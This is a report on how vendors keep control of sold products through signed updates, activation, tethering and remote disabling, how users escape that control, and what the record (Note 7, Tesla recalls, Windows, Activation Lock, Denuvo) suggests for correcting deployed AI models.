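# Vendor control of products after sale, how users escape it, and what this predicts for AI

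## What control a vendor can keep after a product is sold

Many products now contain software that the vendor, meaning the company that makes or supplies the product, can change, restrict or switch off long after the sale. Vendors keep some of this control over phones, game consoles, cars, tractors and satellite internet terminals. They use it to repair faults, deter theft, collect payment and enforce their terms. Some of these uses protect people. A safety lever is any means by which a vendor can reduce harm from a product already in use.

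The iPhone is a good first example because Apple has documented much of how it controls the phone. A year after the sale, Apple can still send the phone new software and decide which versions the owner may install. If the owner wipes the phone, it has to be set up again through an Apple server before it will work. But Apple cannot update a phone that stays off the network.

### How a device checks its software

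Firmware is the low-level software that is stored in a device's own memory and runs its hardware. To stop anyone else from replacing it, a vendor marks its software using a secret signing key and puts a matching public key in every device. Anyone can use the public key to check a mark, but only the holder of the signing key can make one.

An iPhone starts checking the signatures on its software when the owner switches it on. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor first runs the Boot ROM, code that Apple fixes in the chip during manufacture and that contains Apple's public key. The Boot ROM runs the next program, a loader named iBoot, only after verifying its signature. iBoot does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. If iBoot fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore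 the factory settings. MIT PDOS's *case study* of iOS security notes that this design lets Apple update the loader and the kernel but not the Boot ROM. Apple therefore can't correct a mistake in the Boot ROM on chips it has already made.

A phone that checked only for Apple's signature would accept an old version of the software with a known security hole, because that version's signature is still genuine. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how a server prevents this. Before installing new software, the phone sends the server a cryptographic fingerprint of each part of the software, a random number that is used only once, and the serial number of the phone's chip. The server compares the fingerprints with a list of versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, the server adds the chip's number and signs the result, and the phone verifies that signature when it starts up.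 The chip number prevents anyone from using the approval on another phone, and the random number prevents anyone from saving the approval and reusing it later.

Apple uses this power quickly. It released iOS 18.6 on 29 July 2025 and had stopped approving it by 22 August, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6* (2025). By then Apple had released two newer updates, one of them with a major security patch. Owners who had updated could no longer go back to 18.6. Phones still running it kept working because they already held a valid approval.

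Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof to a server that its software is unmodified. Typically the hardware measures the running software, adds a fresh random number from the server, and signs both with a key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. A server can refuse service to a device that gives no valid proof, so a console maker, for example, could keep altered consoles out of online play. Attestation is vulnerable because the key is stored in a chip that the user physically possesses.

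### Four kinds of control

Update control is the vendor's power to change a product's software after delivery. Apple's signing server is a strict form of it, because Apple decides whether owners can move to a newer or older version, as well as which updates to send them.

Activation means that a product will not work until the vendor permits it. An iPhone, for example, requests an activation certificate from Apple during setup. According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, if a user has turned on the anti-theft lock, setup requires that user's account details and cannot continue without a valid certificate. A thief therefore cannot make the phone usable by wiping it.

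Tethering means that a product keeps needing the vendor's servers to work. Users may not notice this until a server fails. In November 2021, an outage of Tesla's app locked hundreds of drivers out of their cars, according to the GNU Project's *Proprietary Tethers*, a catalogue by free-software campaigners who oppose tethering.

Remote disabling means switching off a delivered product, or part of it, from a distance. In 2016 Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones began to overheat and catch fire. A recall brought back more than 90 percent of the affected phones (Tusikov 2019, *Regulation through “bricking”*). Samsung sent the remaining phones in the United States an update that stopped them from charging and from working as mobile devices. A vendor can also disable a product by turning off the server it depends on, as Nest did with its Revolv home hub the same year. Remote disabling therefore works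 through update control or tethering, and it can be no more reliable than the one it uses.

Two questions help to tell these powers apart. Where does the decision happen, and who physically holds the part that makes it?

| Kind of control | Where the decision happens | Who holds the part that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Update control | On the device, in the signature check; for the iPhone, also on Apple's server | The user holds the check; the vendor holds the signing key and any server |
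| Activation | On the vendor's server, at setup | The vendor, though the user holds the device that enforces the answer |
| Tethering | On the vendor's server, for as long as the product is in use | The vendor |
| Remote disabling | At the vendor, which sends an update or shuts off a server | The user holds the device that must install the update; the vendor holds the server |

A check inside a device has to withstand attacks for years from anyone with patience and equipment, and the vendor may not be able to repair it. If the check runs on the vendor's own server, the vendor can monitor it, fix it overnight and change the rules without anyone's consent. Activation on an iPhone uses both. Apple's server decides whether to issue a certificate, but software on the phone stops the setup when no certificate arrives, so a user who could alter that software would not need the certificate.

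A tethered product is harder to free if the vendor's server does work for it, such as storing data or carrying a signal, because altering the device does not replace that work. Vendors probably keep the most control where their servers supply something users cannot supply themselves, and the least where the server only gives permission. This is a guess based on how the products are designed, and only the record of actual products can test it.

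### How users get out

Escape is any way a user ends up outside the vendor's control. The most visible form is breaking the lock, which means defeating the check that stops a device from running software the vendor hasn't approved. The motive is often ordinary. For example, MIT PDOS mentions the many iPhone owners who wanted to add features to the operating system.

Refusing updates takes no skill, but an owner who stays on the old version remains exposed to any flaws the new one would have fixed. Vendors tolerate this to different degrees. Nest's licence, which Tusikov quotes, told customers who did not want automatic updates that "your remedy is to stop using the Product."

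A user can also trick the server into accepting a modified device, or one not entitled to the service, as genuine. The random number and chip number in Apple's procedure are meant to prevent this. When the trick works, the user keeps the vendor's service but escapes its rules, and the vendor may still count the device as one it controls.

In substitution, the user leaves the lock in place and switches to another product that does the same job. Tusikov treats this as the main option for consumers who dislike a smart device's terms, but notes that a suitable alternative may not exist and that switching has drawbacks. A stronger lock doesn't prevent substitution, and could encourage it if it annoys people enough.

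Two measures describe how far users have escaped a vendor's control. The first break is the first time someone publicly defeats a product's lock. The escape rate is the share of products in use that are outside the vendor's control at a given time. The escape rate can stay near zero after the first break if nearly every owner leaves the lock in place.

### Zittrain and "The Tethered Economy"

The best-known prediction that vendors would keep control of what they sold is in a 2008 book by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. He argued that personal computers and the internet had flourished because they were "generative", meaning that anyone could write new software for them without asking the maker. The same openness let in malicious code. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, predicted that frustrated users would retreat to phones, consoles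 and video recorders that only the vendor could change. Zittrain calls these appliances tethered because vendors can alter them remotely, which this report calls update control. Later writers use "tethered" to mean dependent on a server, but update control and server dependence do not always occur together.

Zittrain's main example was a patent case. In August 2006 a federal court in Marshall, Texas ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes in its customers' homes. The order affected millions of boxes. To comply, EchoStar would only have had to put a disabling update on its central server and wait for the boxes to connect. The order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote, and no box had been disabled. Still, the case showed that anyone who can compel a vendor can use the vendor's power over its products.

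Zittrain expected regulators to use that power to have limits built in before the sale, order changes to products already in people's homes, and carry out surveillance. The FBI had secretly ordered at least one carmaker to turn an in-car assistance system into a listening device, and the public learned of it only because the manufacturer objected. Enforcement of this kind needs few people, so police, landlords or employers can no longer check it by refusing to cooperate. Authoritarian states could easily adopt it, and a court's mistakes would affect every device at once. Ownership would become "contingent", closer to renting, because the product could change at any moment.

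Zittrain also acknowledged that remote updates deliver security fixes and new features, and that no single tethered product is bad on its own; the harm would come from a wholesale shift to them. Zittrain accepted that complete elimination would be ideal in a few cases, such as leaked medical records and nuclear weapon designs. Zittrain also conceded that a regulator able to reliably recall something after release can be more willing to allow its release, which matters for safety. In the book's later chapter on remedies, *Strategies for a Generative Future*, Zittrain (2008) treated tethered appliances as "here to stay" and looked for ways to make them tolerable, such as a right for users to take their data elsewhere. A decade later, Boing Boing (2018) reported Zittrain's proposals for dealing with abandoned products, which included a "networked safety bond" that makers of connected devices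 would post and an offline mode in which an unsafe device could still partly function.

"Perfect enforcement" is frightening only if the enforcement works, and Zittrain partly recognized that the evidence for this was weak. Most systems for restricting copying had failed, Zittrain reports, because skilled users cracked them early or buyers rejected them. A new protection scheme for high-definition discs was broken soon after its unveiling in 2007. Once one capable person has written a workaround, others need only double-click an icon to use it. However, Zittrain also observes that most people slow down for a speed bump rather than look for a way around it, which would keep escape rates low even after a scheme is broken. Zittrain attributes the failures to the wide availability of open computers, which gave anyone who disliked a restriction an alternative. Perfect enforcement would require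 those alternatives to become scarce.

Critics doubted that tethered devices would displace open ones. Adam Thierer, writing on the Technology Liberation Front blog, accused Zittrain of posing a false choice and expected the two kinds of device to coexist. That is a reasonable reply to the fear that openness will die out, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants to use vendor control for safety, because users can easily switch when open devices are plentiful.

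*The Tethered Economy* (Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, 2019) shifted the concern from governments to sellers. Perzanowski, in Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020), defines tethering as making a product depend on its seller "for its ordinary use." Hoofnagle and colleagues acknowledge that connection has benefits, but they fear that automated enforcement will replace legal process, leaving consumers with legal rights they cannot use, and that buyers who cannot easily switch will become like captive visitors in an amusement park. They also argue that harm to individual buyers and harm to competition worsen each other.

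Their remedies include a right to repair, disclosure of how long a product should last, and a kill switch that would let owners disconnect a product from its seller and keep it. But an owner who used the switch to escape an abusive seller could also cut the product off from a recall. Samsung's update for the phones that were catching fire, for example, worked only on phones that were still receiving updates.

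### Where AI comes in

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its vendor controls, and customers use it over a network. Proposals to correct AI models after deployment are easiest to carry out here, because the vendor holds the model and its decisions are made on the vendor's servers. An installed model runs on a customer's own systems or device under the vendor's terms, so the customer has physical possession, as a console's owner does. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, resembles the old vinyl record in Zittrain's comparison, which the musician could re-record but never recall. Any of the three can drive an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and a vendor would want to be able to reach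 an agent that had a dangerous fault.

How well has each kind of control held on ordinary devices, and how many users have got past it? How well does that record predict vendors' ability to control AI agents on their own servers and models on other people's machines?

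## Safety updates and the devices they never reach

An update is often the cheapest way to repair a dangerous fault in a product already sold. The vendor writes the fix once, and nobody has to post a phone back or drive to a garage. But a vendor can rely on an update to fix the fault only if the update reaches the device, the device installs it, and the user cannot go back to the old version. Apple's signing server stops users from going back, but it does nothing for an iPhone whose owner never installs the update.

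### Coverage and exposure

Coverage is the share of devices in use that run the fixed software. It is the product of three shares:

C = r × i × k

Here r is the share of devices the update reaches, i is the share of those that install it, and k is the share of the installing devices that keep it. If the vendor has blocked every way to return to an earlier version, k is 1.

Suppose a vendor has a million devices in use. A safety update reaches 95 percent of them, and the rest are offline or too old to receive it. Of the devices it reaches, 90 percent install it, and 98 percent of those keep it. Coverage is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84 percent. About 162,000 devices still have the fault, although no single step lost more than a tenth of the devices.

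The coverage figure doesn't include how long the other 838,000 devices waited for the fix. If they install the update at a steady pace over 30 days, they wait 15 days on average, which adds up to 12.6 million device-days of exposure to the fault. The 162,000 that never get the fix (counting the few that go back to the old version as never fixed) add another 14.6 million over the first 90 days. The total is about 27 million device-days, against 90 million with no update. So the update removes about 70 percent of the exposure in its first three months, compared with final coverage of about 84 percent.

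This also lets us compare a faster rollout with one that reaches more devices. Finishing the rollout in 10 days instead of 30 would save 8.4 million device-days, with no further savings after that. Raising the installation share from 90 to 95 percent would save only 3.5 million in the first 90 days, but the saving would keep growing and overtake that of the faster rollout after about six and a half months. Speed therefore matters most for a battery that may catch fire this month, while reaching the remaining devices matters more for a security flaw that attackers will exploit for years.

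### Phones with dangerous batteries

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, which caught fire in 2016, is a clear case of a vendor using updates to get a dangerous product out of use. Samsung first relied on people returning the phones. By late September it had recovered 60 percent of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). By November people had returned nearly 85 percent of the American phones, leaving around 285,000 unreturned.

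Samsung then made the unreturned phones unpleasant to use with an update that displayed a recall message every time the owner turned on the screen and limited the battery charge to 60 percent (Kastrenakes, 2016, *Samsung says 'nearly 85 percent' of Note 7s have been returned*). On 9 December, Samsung (2016) announced that returns had passed 93 percent and that a final update, starting on 19 December, would stop the remaining American phones from charging. Kastrenakes (2016) put the number of those American phones at about 133,000.

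More than half of the phones missing in November had therefore come back before Samsung sent the final update. The repeated messages and reduced battery capacity probably helped. But Samsung was also offering refunds and other financial incentives, so we can't tell from the return figures how much the updates contributed and how much the incentives did.

Samsung could not deliver the final update alone, because American phone carriers pass updates on to the phones on their networks. According to Android Authority, T-Mobile planned to send it on 27 December, AT&T on 5 January and Sprint on 8 January. Verizon, the largest carrier, at first refused because it was concerned about customers who had no other phone. It changed its mind on 15 December (Pressman, 2016, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*). For about six days, it looked as if the update would miss every Note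 7 on Verizon's network, whatever the owners did. T-Mobile had begun sending the update by 28 December (Pressman, 2016, *T-Mobile Starts Sending Out Killer Update for Samsung Galaxy Note 7*).

The return figures don't show how many of the last 133,000 phones installed the update. A phone switched off in a drawer would not have received it, but would not have been charging either. The update mattered most for phones in daily use, which were also the easiest to reach.

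In 2025, Google took a milder approach than Samsung had and left owners with working phones. In January it sent an automatic update to the Pixel 4a, a phone from 2020, that reduced the usable battery capacity of some units to lower the risk of overheating. A similar update in July limited Pixel 6a batteries once they had been through 400 charging cycles. Google offered affected owners a free battery replacement or compensation. Owners had no say in whether the limit applied, and many complained that their phones now ran for a much shorter time. The suspect batteries also stay in use until someone replaces them.

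### The recall of two million Teslas

The data are better for cars, because American manufacturers must report every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have fixed. The largest example here involves Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles.

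The regulator eventually reviewed 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 467 of them fell into three patterns: the car ran into something in its path, it lost its grip on a slippery road, or the driver switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Fourteen people died in the frontal crashes. For 109 of those frontal crashes, the regulator could work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in more than half of the 109 that was at least five seconds before impact. Many of these drivers had evidently stopped watching the road.

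On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and began sending them new software with stricter checks on drivers. It did so without accepting the regulator's analysis, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*. Delivery went well. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the count for each quarter:

| End of quarter | Cars fixed | Share of recalled cars | Cars not yet fixed |
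|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Two other Tesla recalls with software fixes did slightly better. One, for a failure to detect an unlatched hood, had reached 99.3 percent of 1.85 million cars by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). The other, for doors that could unlock in a crash, had reached 99.4 percent of about 120,000 cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V862* (2026).

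Recalls that need a garage visit generally have much lower completion rates. In America the rate has typically been around two-thirds, with wide variation, because the owner has to read a letter, book an appointment and do without the car. I don't think the method of delivery explains the whole gap, since Teslas are young cars and owners of old cars are the hardest to bring in.

 A frightening fault and a full refund can also bring a physical recall close to the same level, as the Note 7 showed.

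The quarterly counts also allow a rough estimate of how much time the cars spent on the old software. If they installed the update at an even pace up to the end of March 2024, the total for those sixteen weeks was about 340,000 car-years. The next 21 months added only about 100,000. The first figure could be far too high, because many cars may have updated within days. It would fall to about 130,000 if the 1.8 million cars fixed by the end of March had waited two weeks on average.

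Either way, the wait before the update existed was probably worse. The regulator opened its investigation 28 months before the recall, and in that time even a fleet of one million cars would have accumulated more than two million car-years without the update. Faster delivery could not have removed that delay, because the time went into establishing that there was a defect and agreeing on a remedy.

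### How fast ordinary updates spread

Most updates carry security fixes and new features, and come without a recall or publicity. Apple's figures give an idea of how many owners install them. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Are Running iOS 26* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026, about five months after iOS 26 was released, 66 percent of all iPhones were running it, along with 74 percent of those introduced in the previous four years. The figures for iOS 18 in January 2025 were 68 and 76 percent.

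Apple counted only iPhones that made a transaction on its App Store that day. Phones that rarely go online, or whose owners never download anything, are likely to be missing and are probably behind on updates too. The figures also show only the major version of iOS, which is a poor guide to safety because a phone on an older version may have recent security fixes, while one on iOS 26 may lack the latest ones.

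The 34 percent of iPhones not on iOS 26 include models too old to run it. The 26 percent of recent iPhones without it are more informative, because Apple had offered those owners the update and they had not installed it. Some had refused it, and others were presumably waiting, short of storage or using a phone that an employer manages. Waiting is reasonable, since updates sometimes damage products and Apple does not let owners return to the earlier version. Blocking downgrades raises k in the coverage formula, but it may lower i by making cautious owners wait.

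On Android phones, much of the delay arises before the owner has any choice. Google publishes security fixes every month, the phone's maker adapts them to each model, and a carrier may then have to approve the result. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, collected about 367,000 official update records for 599 devices from four makers, covering 2014 to 2023. Google's own Pixel phones received the fixes every month without delay. The other makers' phones did not:

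| Maker | Average updates per device | Average time from first to last update | Average delay after Google published the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 16.5 | 757 days | 140 days |
| Oppo | 8 | 583 days | 35 days |
| Xiaomi | 3 | 170 days | 32 days |

Much of Samsung's long average delay comes from a minority of models; 211 of the 256 devices measured averaged less than 70 days. Xiaomi's short delay is less impressive than it looks because it covers only the few updates Xiaomi released.

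These records show which updates the makers released but not which ones owners installed. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, 2021) measured both for the United States by comparing carriers' announcements from 2015 to 2019 with the software versions visible in 152 million requests to an American social network during 2019. Makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release a security update, and phones took a median of 11 more days to install it. The 11 days may overstate the owners' share of the delay, because carriers release updates in batches and people in the data opened the app only about once every six days.

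Acar and colleagues found that the 24-day figure applies only to phones on a monthly update schedule. The delay was 41 days for phones on a quarterly schedule and 63 days for those updated twice a year. Jones also found that the average carrier-supported model received just over a third of the monthly updates. A later update normally includes the earlier fixes, so a phone that misses a month usually gets them later.

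The gap becomes permanent when the maker stops supporting the phone. Acar and colleagues matched known security flaws to phones by Android version and chip. They estimated that an average phone accumulates 382 unpatched flaws within two years of its last update, about 50 of them critical. This method doesn't test whether the flaws actually affect a phone, so the true number may be lower. Acar and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than a billion Android devices no longer received security fixes in 2020.

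Even devices on a maker's support list can go without updates. Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 5G for monthly updates, yet four versions sold in the United States had received none for almost ten months. By then, Acar and colleagues could match 142 published flaws to those versions, including six that were critical and open to remote attack.

Owners who refuse updates are harder to count. Jones's 11-day median leaves them out because it covers only phones that did update. Still, the evidence suggests that on Android, at least in the years studied, makers and carriers left more phones exposed than owners who refused updates did. Forcing installation or blocking the return to old versions might help with refusal, but neither can protect a phone whose maker has stopped writing fixes.

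### When the user can switch the fix off

Nearly all the cars in the Autopilot recall run the new software, but that share overstates the recall's coverage because one of its five parts worked only if the driver had chosen a new way of switching Autopilot on. Drivers sometimes turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering without noticing, while the car kept controlling its own speed. This part of the recall made the car slow down more noticeably when that happened.

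That option was off by default in cars already on the road. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the driver had to turn it on from a menu, could turn it off just as easily, and could do either while driving. Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes since carmaker*, reported that Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned how something could count as a remedy if it was not turned on.

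Coverage for this part of the recall depends on how many drivers turned the option on, so 98.8 percent is the wrong measure. If one driver in ten had turned it on, coverage would have been just under 10 percent. The actual share is not public. The regulator asked Tesla for weekly counts of cars with the option on and off, but Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first reply, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

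The coverage formula works here if it counts devices in which the protection is active, rather than devices with the right version installed. The last condition then becomes stricter, because the user must not be able to return to the old behaviour even on the new software. A recall with several parts needs a separate coverage figure for each. For example, Tesla's one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings applied whether or not the driver opted in.

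The default setting probably mattered more than whether drivers could turn the protection off. Zittrain's point that most people do not bother to go around speed bumps suggests that most drivers would have left the protection on if Tesla had shipped it that way. The same inertia makes people less likely to use a protection they have to find and switch on.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether an active fix works. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into the recall, partly because of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Its test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began, at least with the cabin camera covered. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, doubted that any monitoring could force drivers to pay attention, since a person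 can look at the road while thinking about something else.

The 20 crashes are weak evidence on their own. The regulator had counted 216 crashes of the same three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty in about four and a half months is a lower rate, but the later count was preliminary and covered only updated cars, and neither count was adjusted for how far the cars had driven on Autopilot. The regulator asked Tesla for that mileage, week by week, for cars with and without the update.

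Tesla also changed part of the fix after releasing it, adjusting how sensitively the car checked the driver's attention just after Autopilot came on. The regulator said it would examine the effects. Whatever they were, the change shows that a vendor can weaken a fix with a later update even when users cannot go back to the old version.

A software fix is easier to judge when it does not depend on the driver's behaviour. In June 2026 the regulator closed an investigation into failing power steering on about 376,000 Teslas after the company had fixed the fault remotely (Quartz, 2026). But even a company that runs its own cars can update all of them without solving the problem. CBT News reported in November 2026 that most of the school-bus violations under review at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, happened after it had finished updating its fleet.

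## Activation, or permission granted before use

Activation requires the user to obtain the vendor's permission, whereas a safety update requires the vendor to reach every device that needs it. The vendor grants permission once, or at long intervals, and the product stores it. To request it, the product sends the vendor's server an identifier for the device and evidence of the right to use the product, such as a licence key or an account password. If the server approves the request, it returns a certificate or token signed with the vendor's key. The product then checks the stored permission itself, so an activated computer still works offline.

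The vendor's server decides whether to permit use, but the user's device has to enforce that decision. The signature prevents people from forging a permission, but it doesn't protect the code that checks for the permission and stops the product if there is none. Someone who can change that code doesn't need to forge anything. The server won't detect the change, because the altered product never has to contact it.

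How hard activation is to bypass depends on the device. An iPhone protects its setup software with the same chain of signature checks as the rest of the system. The owner of a personal computer can run any program and alter almost any file, so the activation checks in Windows and PC games have to withstand tampering by the owner.

### Windows since 2001

Microsoft brought activation to Windows with Windows XP in October 2001. Retail buyers had 30 days after installing it to obtain an activation code, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Operating System Activation Aims at Piracy* (2001), and Microsoft had already tested the technology on Office for two years. Microsoft (2001) said the activation server only checked that nobody had used a product key on more computers than the licence allowed.

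Activation was aimed at "casual copying", which meant buying one copy and sharing it with friends or installing it on several computers. The Register's *How XP WPA will squeeze more money out of businesses* (2001) complained that this targeted ordinary people rather than professional pirates. The complaint was fair, but the choice of target also explains how a fairly weak lock could be useful. Someone borrowing a disc will often give up when the second computer rejects the key, while a counterfeiter selling thousands of copies earns enough to justify looking for a way around it.

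Nobody knows how much copying there was to prevent. A Microsoft bulletin attributed up to 50 percent of piracy to casual copying. A later version, reproduced by Schulman (2002) in *JSI Tip 5679. Technical Details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation*, instead attributed up to half of the industry's losses from piracy to it. Shares of piracy and of losses can differ because a copy costs the vendor money only if the person would otherwise have paid. Both figures are also upper limits, so a true share of 10 percent would be consistent with either.

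Estimates of total unlicensed use are no more certain. The software industry's trade association estimated in 2018, from surveys and market data, that 37 percent of the software on personal computers worldwide was unlicensed. That figure covers all software, not just Windows. Activation records can't resolve the uncertainty, because Microsoft's server detects only the copies that request activation.

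Microsoft has become much more lenient with copies that are never activated. Windows XP locked people out if they didn't activate it within 30 days, and Microsoft (2001) warned that people who acquired counterfeit copies would get no technical support, warranty protection or upgrades. Windows 11 keeps running and receiving security updates without activation, but it displays a reminder in the corner of the screen and blocks the settings that change the desktop's appearance.

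The leniency probably makes commercial sense. Most people get Windows on a new computer whose maker has already paid for it, and someone using an unlicensed copy may still buy other Microsoft products. Locking out a paying customer by mistake could cost Microsoft more than tolerating an unlicensed one. Leniency also has a safety rationale, because criminals can easily take over computers without security updates and use them against other people.

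Microsoft still enforces activation. Its *Windows Activation Technologies in Windows 7* describes periodic updates that help customers identify counterfeit software, and an update in November 2025 stopped one popular way of faking activation. A vendor that controls updates can therefore repair an activation check after someone has defeated it, at least on computers that install the update. But the number of people running Windows without permission depends partly on how strict Microsoft chooses to be, so it is a poor measure of how hard activation could be to bypass.

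### Apple's Activation Lock and phone theft

Activation Lock is more plausibly a safety lever, because street thieves often threaten or injure the people they rob. Thieves took more than 51,000 smartphones in London in 2013, according to the Mayor of London. That August, the Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013) announced that the city had joined prosecutors from New York and San Francisco in a campaign for better theft protection. Apple introduced the lock a month later. The owner wants this lock to work, and the person trying to get around it is a thief.

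Officials in the three cities soon reported large falls in phone theft. MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) gave the first figures. AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco* covered the year from September 2013, and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Smartphone Kill Switches Hailed As Phone Thefts Plummet* (2015) covered phones of all makes.

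| City | iPhones, reported in June 2014 | iPhones, September 2013 to September 2014 | All phones, reported in February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Robberies down 38% | Thefts down 40% | Thefts down 22% |
| New York | Robberies down 19%, grand larcenies down 29% | Thefts down 25% | Thefts down 16% |
| London | Thefts down 24% | No separate figure | Thefts down 50%, robberies down 40% |

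A fall in thefts after the lock was introduced doesn't prove that the lock caused it. Policing might have improved, or street crime might have been falling anyway, and the officials who published the figures had campaigned for this kind of lock. A better test is to compare iPhones with other phones in the same city, since better policing should have reduced thefts of both.

The reports don't give a figure for other phones, but we can estimate one. If iPhones made up a share *s* of stolen phones before the lock, then:

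fall for all phones = *s* × fall for iPhones + (1 − *s*) × fall for other phones

If half the stolen phones were iPhones, thefts of other phones would have fallen by 7 percent in New York, compared with 25 percent for iPhones, and by 4 percent in San Francisco, compared with 40 percent for iPhones. If iPhones made up more than about 64 percent of stolen phones in New York, or 55 percent in San Francisco, thefts of other phones in that city must have risen.

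This is decent evidence that the lock reduced iPhone theft in both American cities. It is weaker evidence about theft overall, because some thieves may have switched to other phones. The comparison is also rough, because WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) describes New York's 16 percent as a fall in robberies, which may not cover the same crimes as the iPhone figure. London's largest falls cover all phones, so we can't separate the lock's effect from other changes there.

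The lock may have deterred thefts even of iPhones that didn't have it on, because a thief usually can't tell whether a phone has the lock on before stealing it. If half of all iPhones were locked, a thief would have less reason to steal any iPhone. This could explain why thefts fell during a year in which many iPhones had no protection, since PYMNTS reported that Apple did not turn the lock on by default until September 2014.

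The fall did not last. London police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in 2024, up from fewer than 30,000 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Thieves had found ways to make money from phones without breaking the lock:

- Phone networks in Britain block handsets that owners report stolen, but many networks abroad do not. A thief who gets hold of a phone while it is unlocked, or later gets the owner's password, can sell it abroad as a working phone.
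- A phone that stays locked still contains a screen, cameras and other parts that repairers will buy.
- Some thieves send the owner messages that appear to come from Apple and ask for the account details. An owner who is taken in removes the lock for them.

Apple has tried to close some of these gaps. In January 2024 it introduced an optional setting that makes it harder to change the account password away from home or work, even for someone who knows the phone's passcode. Later that year it extended Activation Lock to some parts, so a repairer can't fully set up one taken from a locked phone.

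Theft might have risen more without the lock. But the lock works by reducing what a thief can earn from a phone, and high prices for parts or strong demand abroad can offset that reduction even if nobody defeats the lock.

### What a few weeks are worth to a game

Publishers of PC games use activation to protect their income, and they need the protection to last for a much shorter time. The best-known system is Irdeto's Denuvo. When a buyer first starts a protected game, a server issues a token for that computer, and the game won't run without it. Denuvo also disguises the code that checks the token. Its marketing director once described it as "hard to crack", not "uncrackable", according to Vice, and said that every unprotected game was cracked on the day of its release.

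William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much the delay is worth. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that the study covered 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Because publishers seldom release sales figures, Volckmann tracked the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing.

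Comparing the sales of cracked and intact games would mislead if the people who break the locks targeted bestsellers first. Volckmann looked for traits that would predict a quick crack and found none. TechSpot reports that popularity, price and genre made no apparent difference, as long as cracking groups were interested in the game at all. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing of cracks as random and compare the sales of cracked games with those of games not yet cracked.

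After a crack, a game earned about 19 percent less each week than it otherwise would have. App2Top gives the effect on a game's total revenue, which depends heavily on the date of the first break:

| First break | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

These figures fit a rule in which the total loss is the weekly loss multiplied by the share of revenue still to come. A 5 percent loss at six weeks implies that the game had about a quarter of its revenue still to earn (0.05 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.26). By twelve weeks there was almost no revenue left to lose, because most people who were going to pay had already done so, even if just as many others were downloading the game for free.

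Across the sample, Denuvo protected a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent of revenue, according to HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*. The median is presumably higher because most games went uncracked for the first twelve weeks and a minority were cracked early. Volckmann saw "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*), since many players dislike it and it can have technical side effects.

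The percentages are less certain than they look. Reviews and player counts don't measure money, so they wouldn't show whether a publisher cut the price after a crack. The timing of a crack could also be related to something Volckmann didn't measure, such as how excited crackers are about a game. The broad pattern is easier to believe, because it follows from the fact that big games earn most of their money soon after release.

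### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo's record since the study has been much worse. A new bypass appeared in late 2025 and worked on one protected game after another. In 2026, PCGamesN's *Things go from bad to worse for Denuvo* relayed reports that every Denuvo game had been cracked or bypassed. Some games now lose their protection at launch or earlier. Denuvo was reportedly defeated in *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* within hours of release, according to Techopedia's *Lego Batman Crack Creates DRM Nightmare for Denuvo* (2026), and in Capcom's *Pragmata* two days before release, according to Outlook Respawn.

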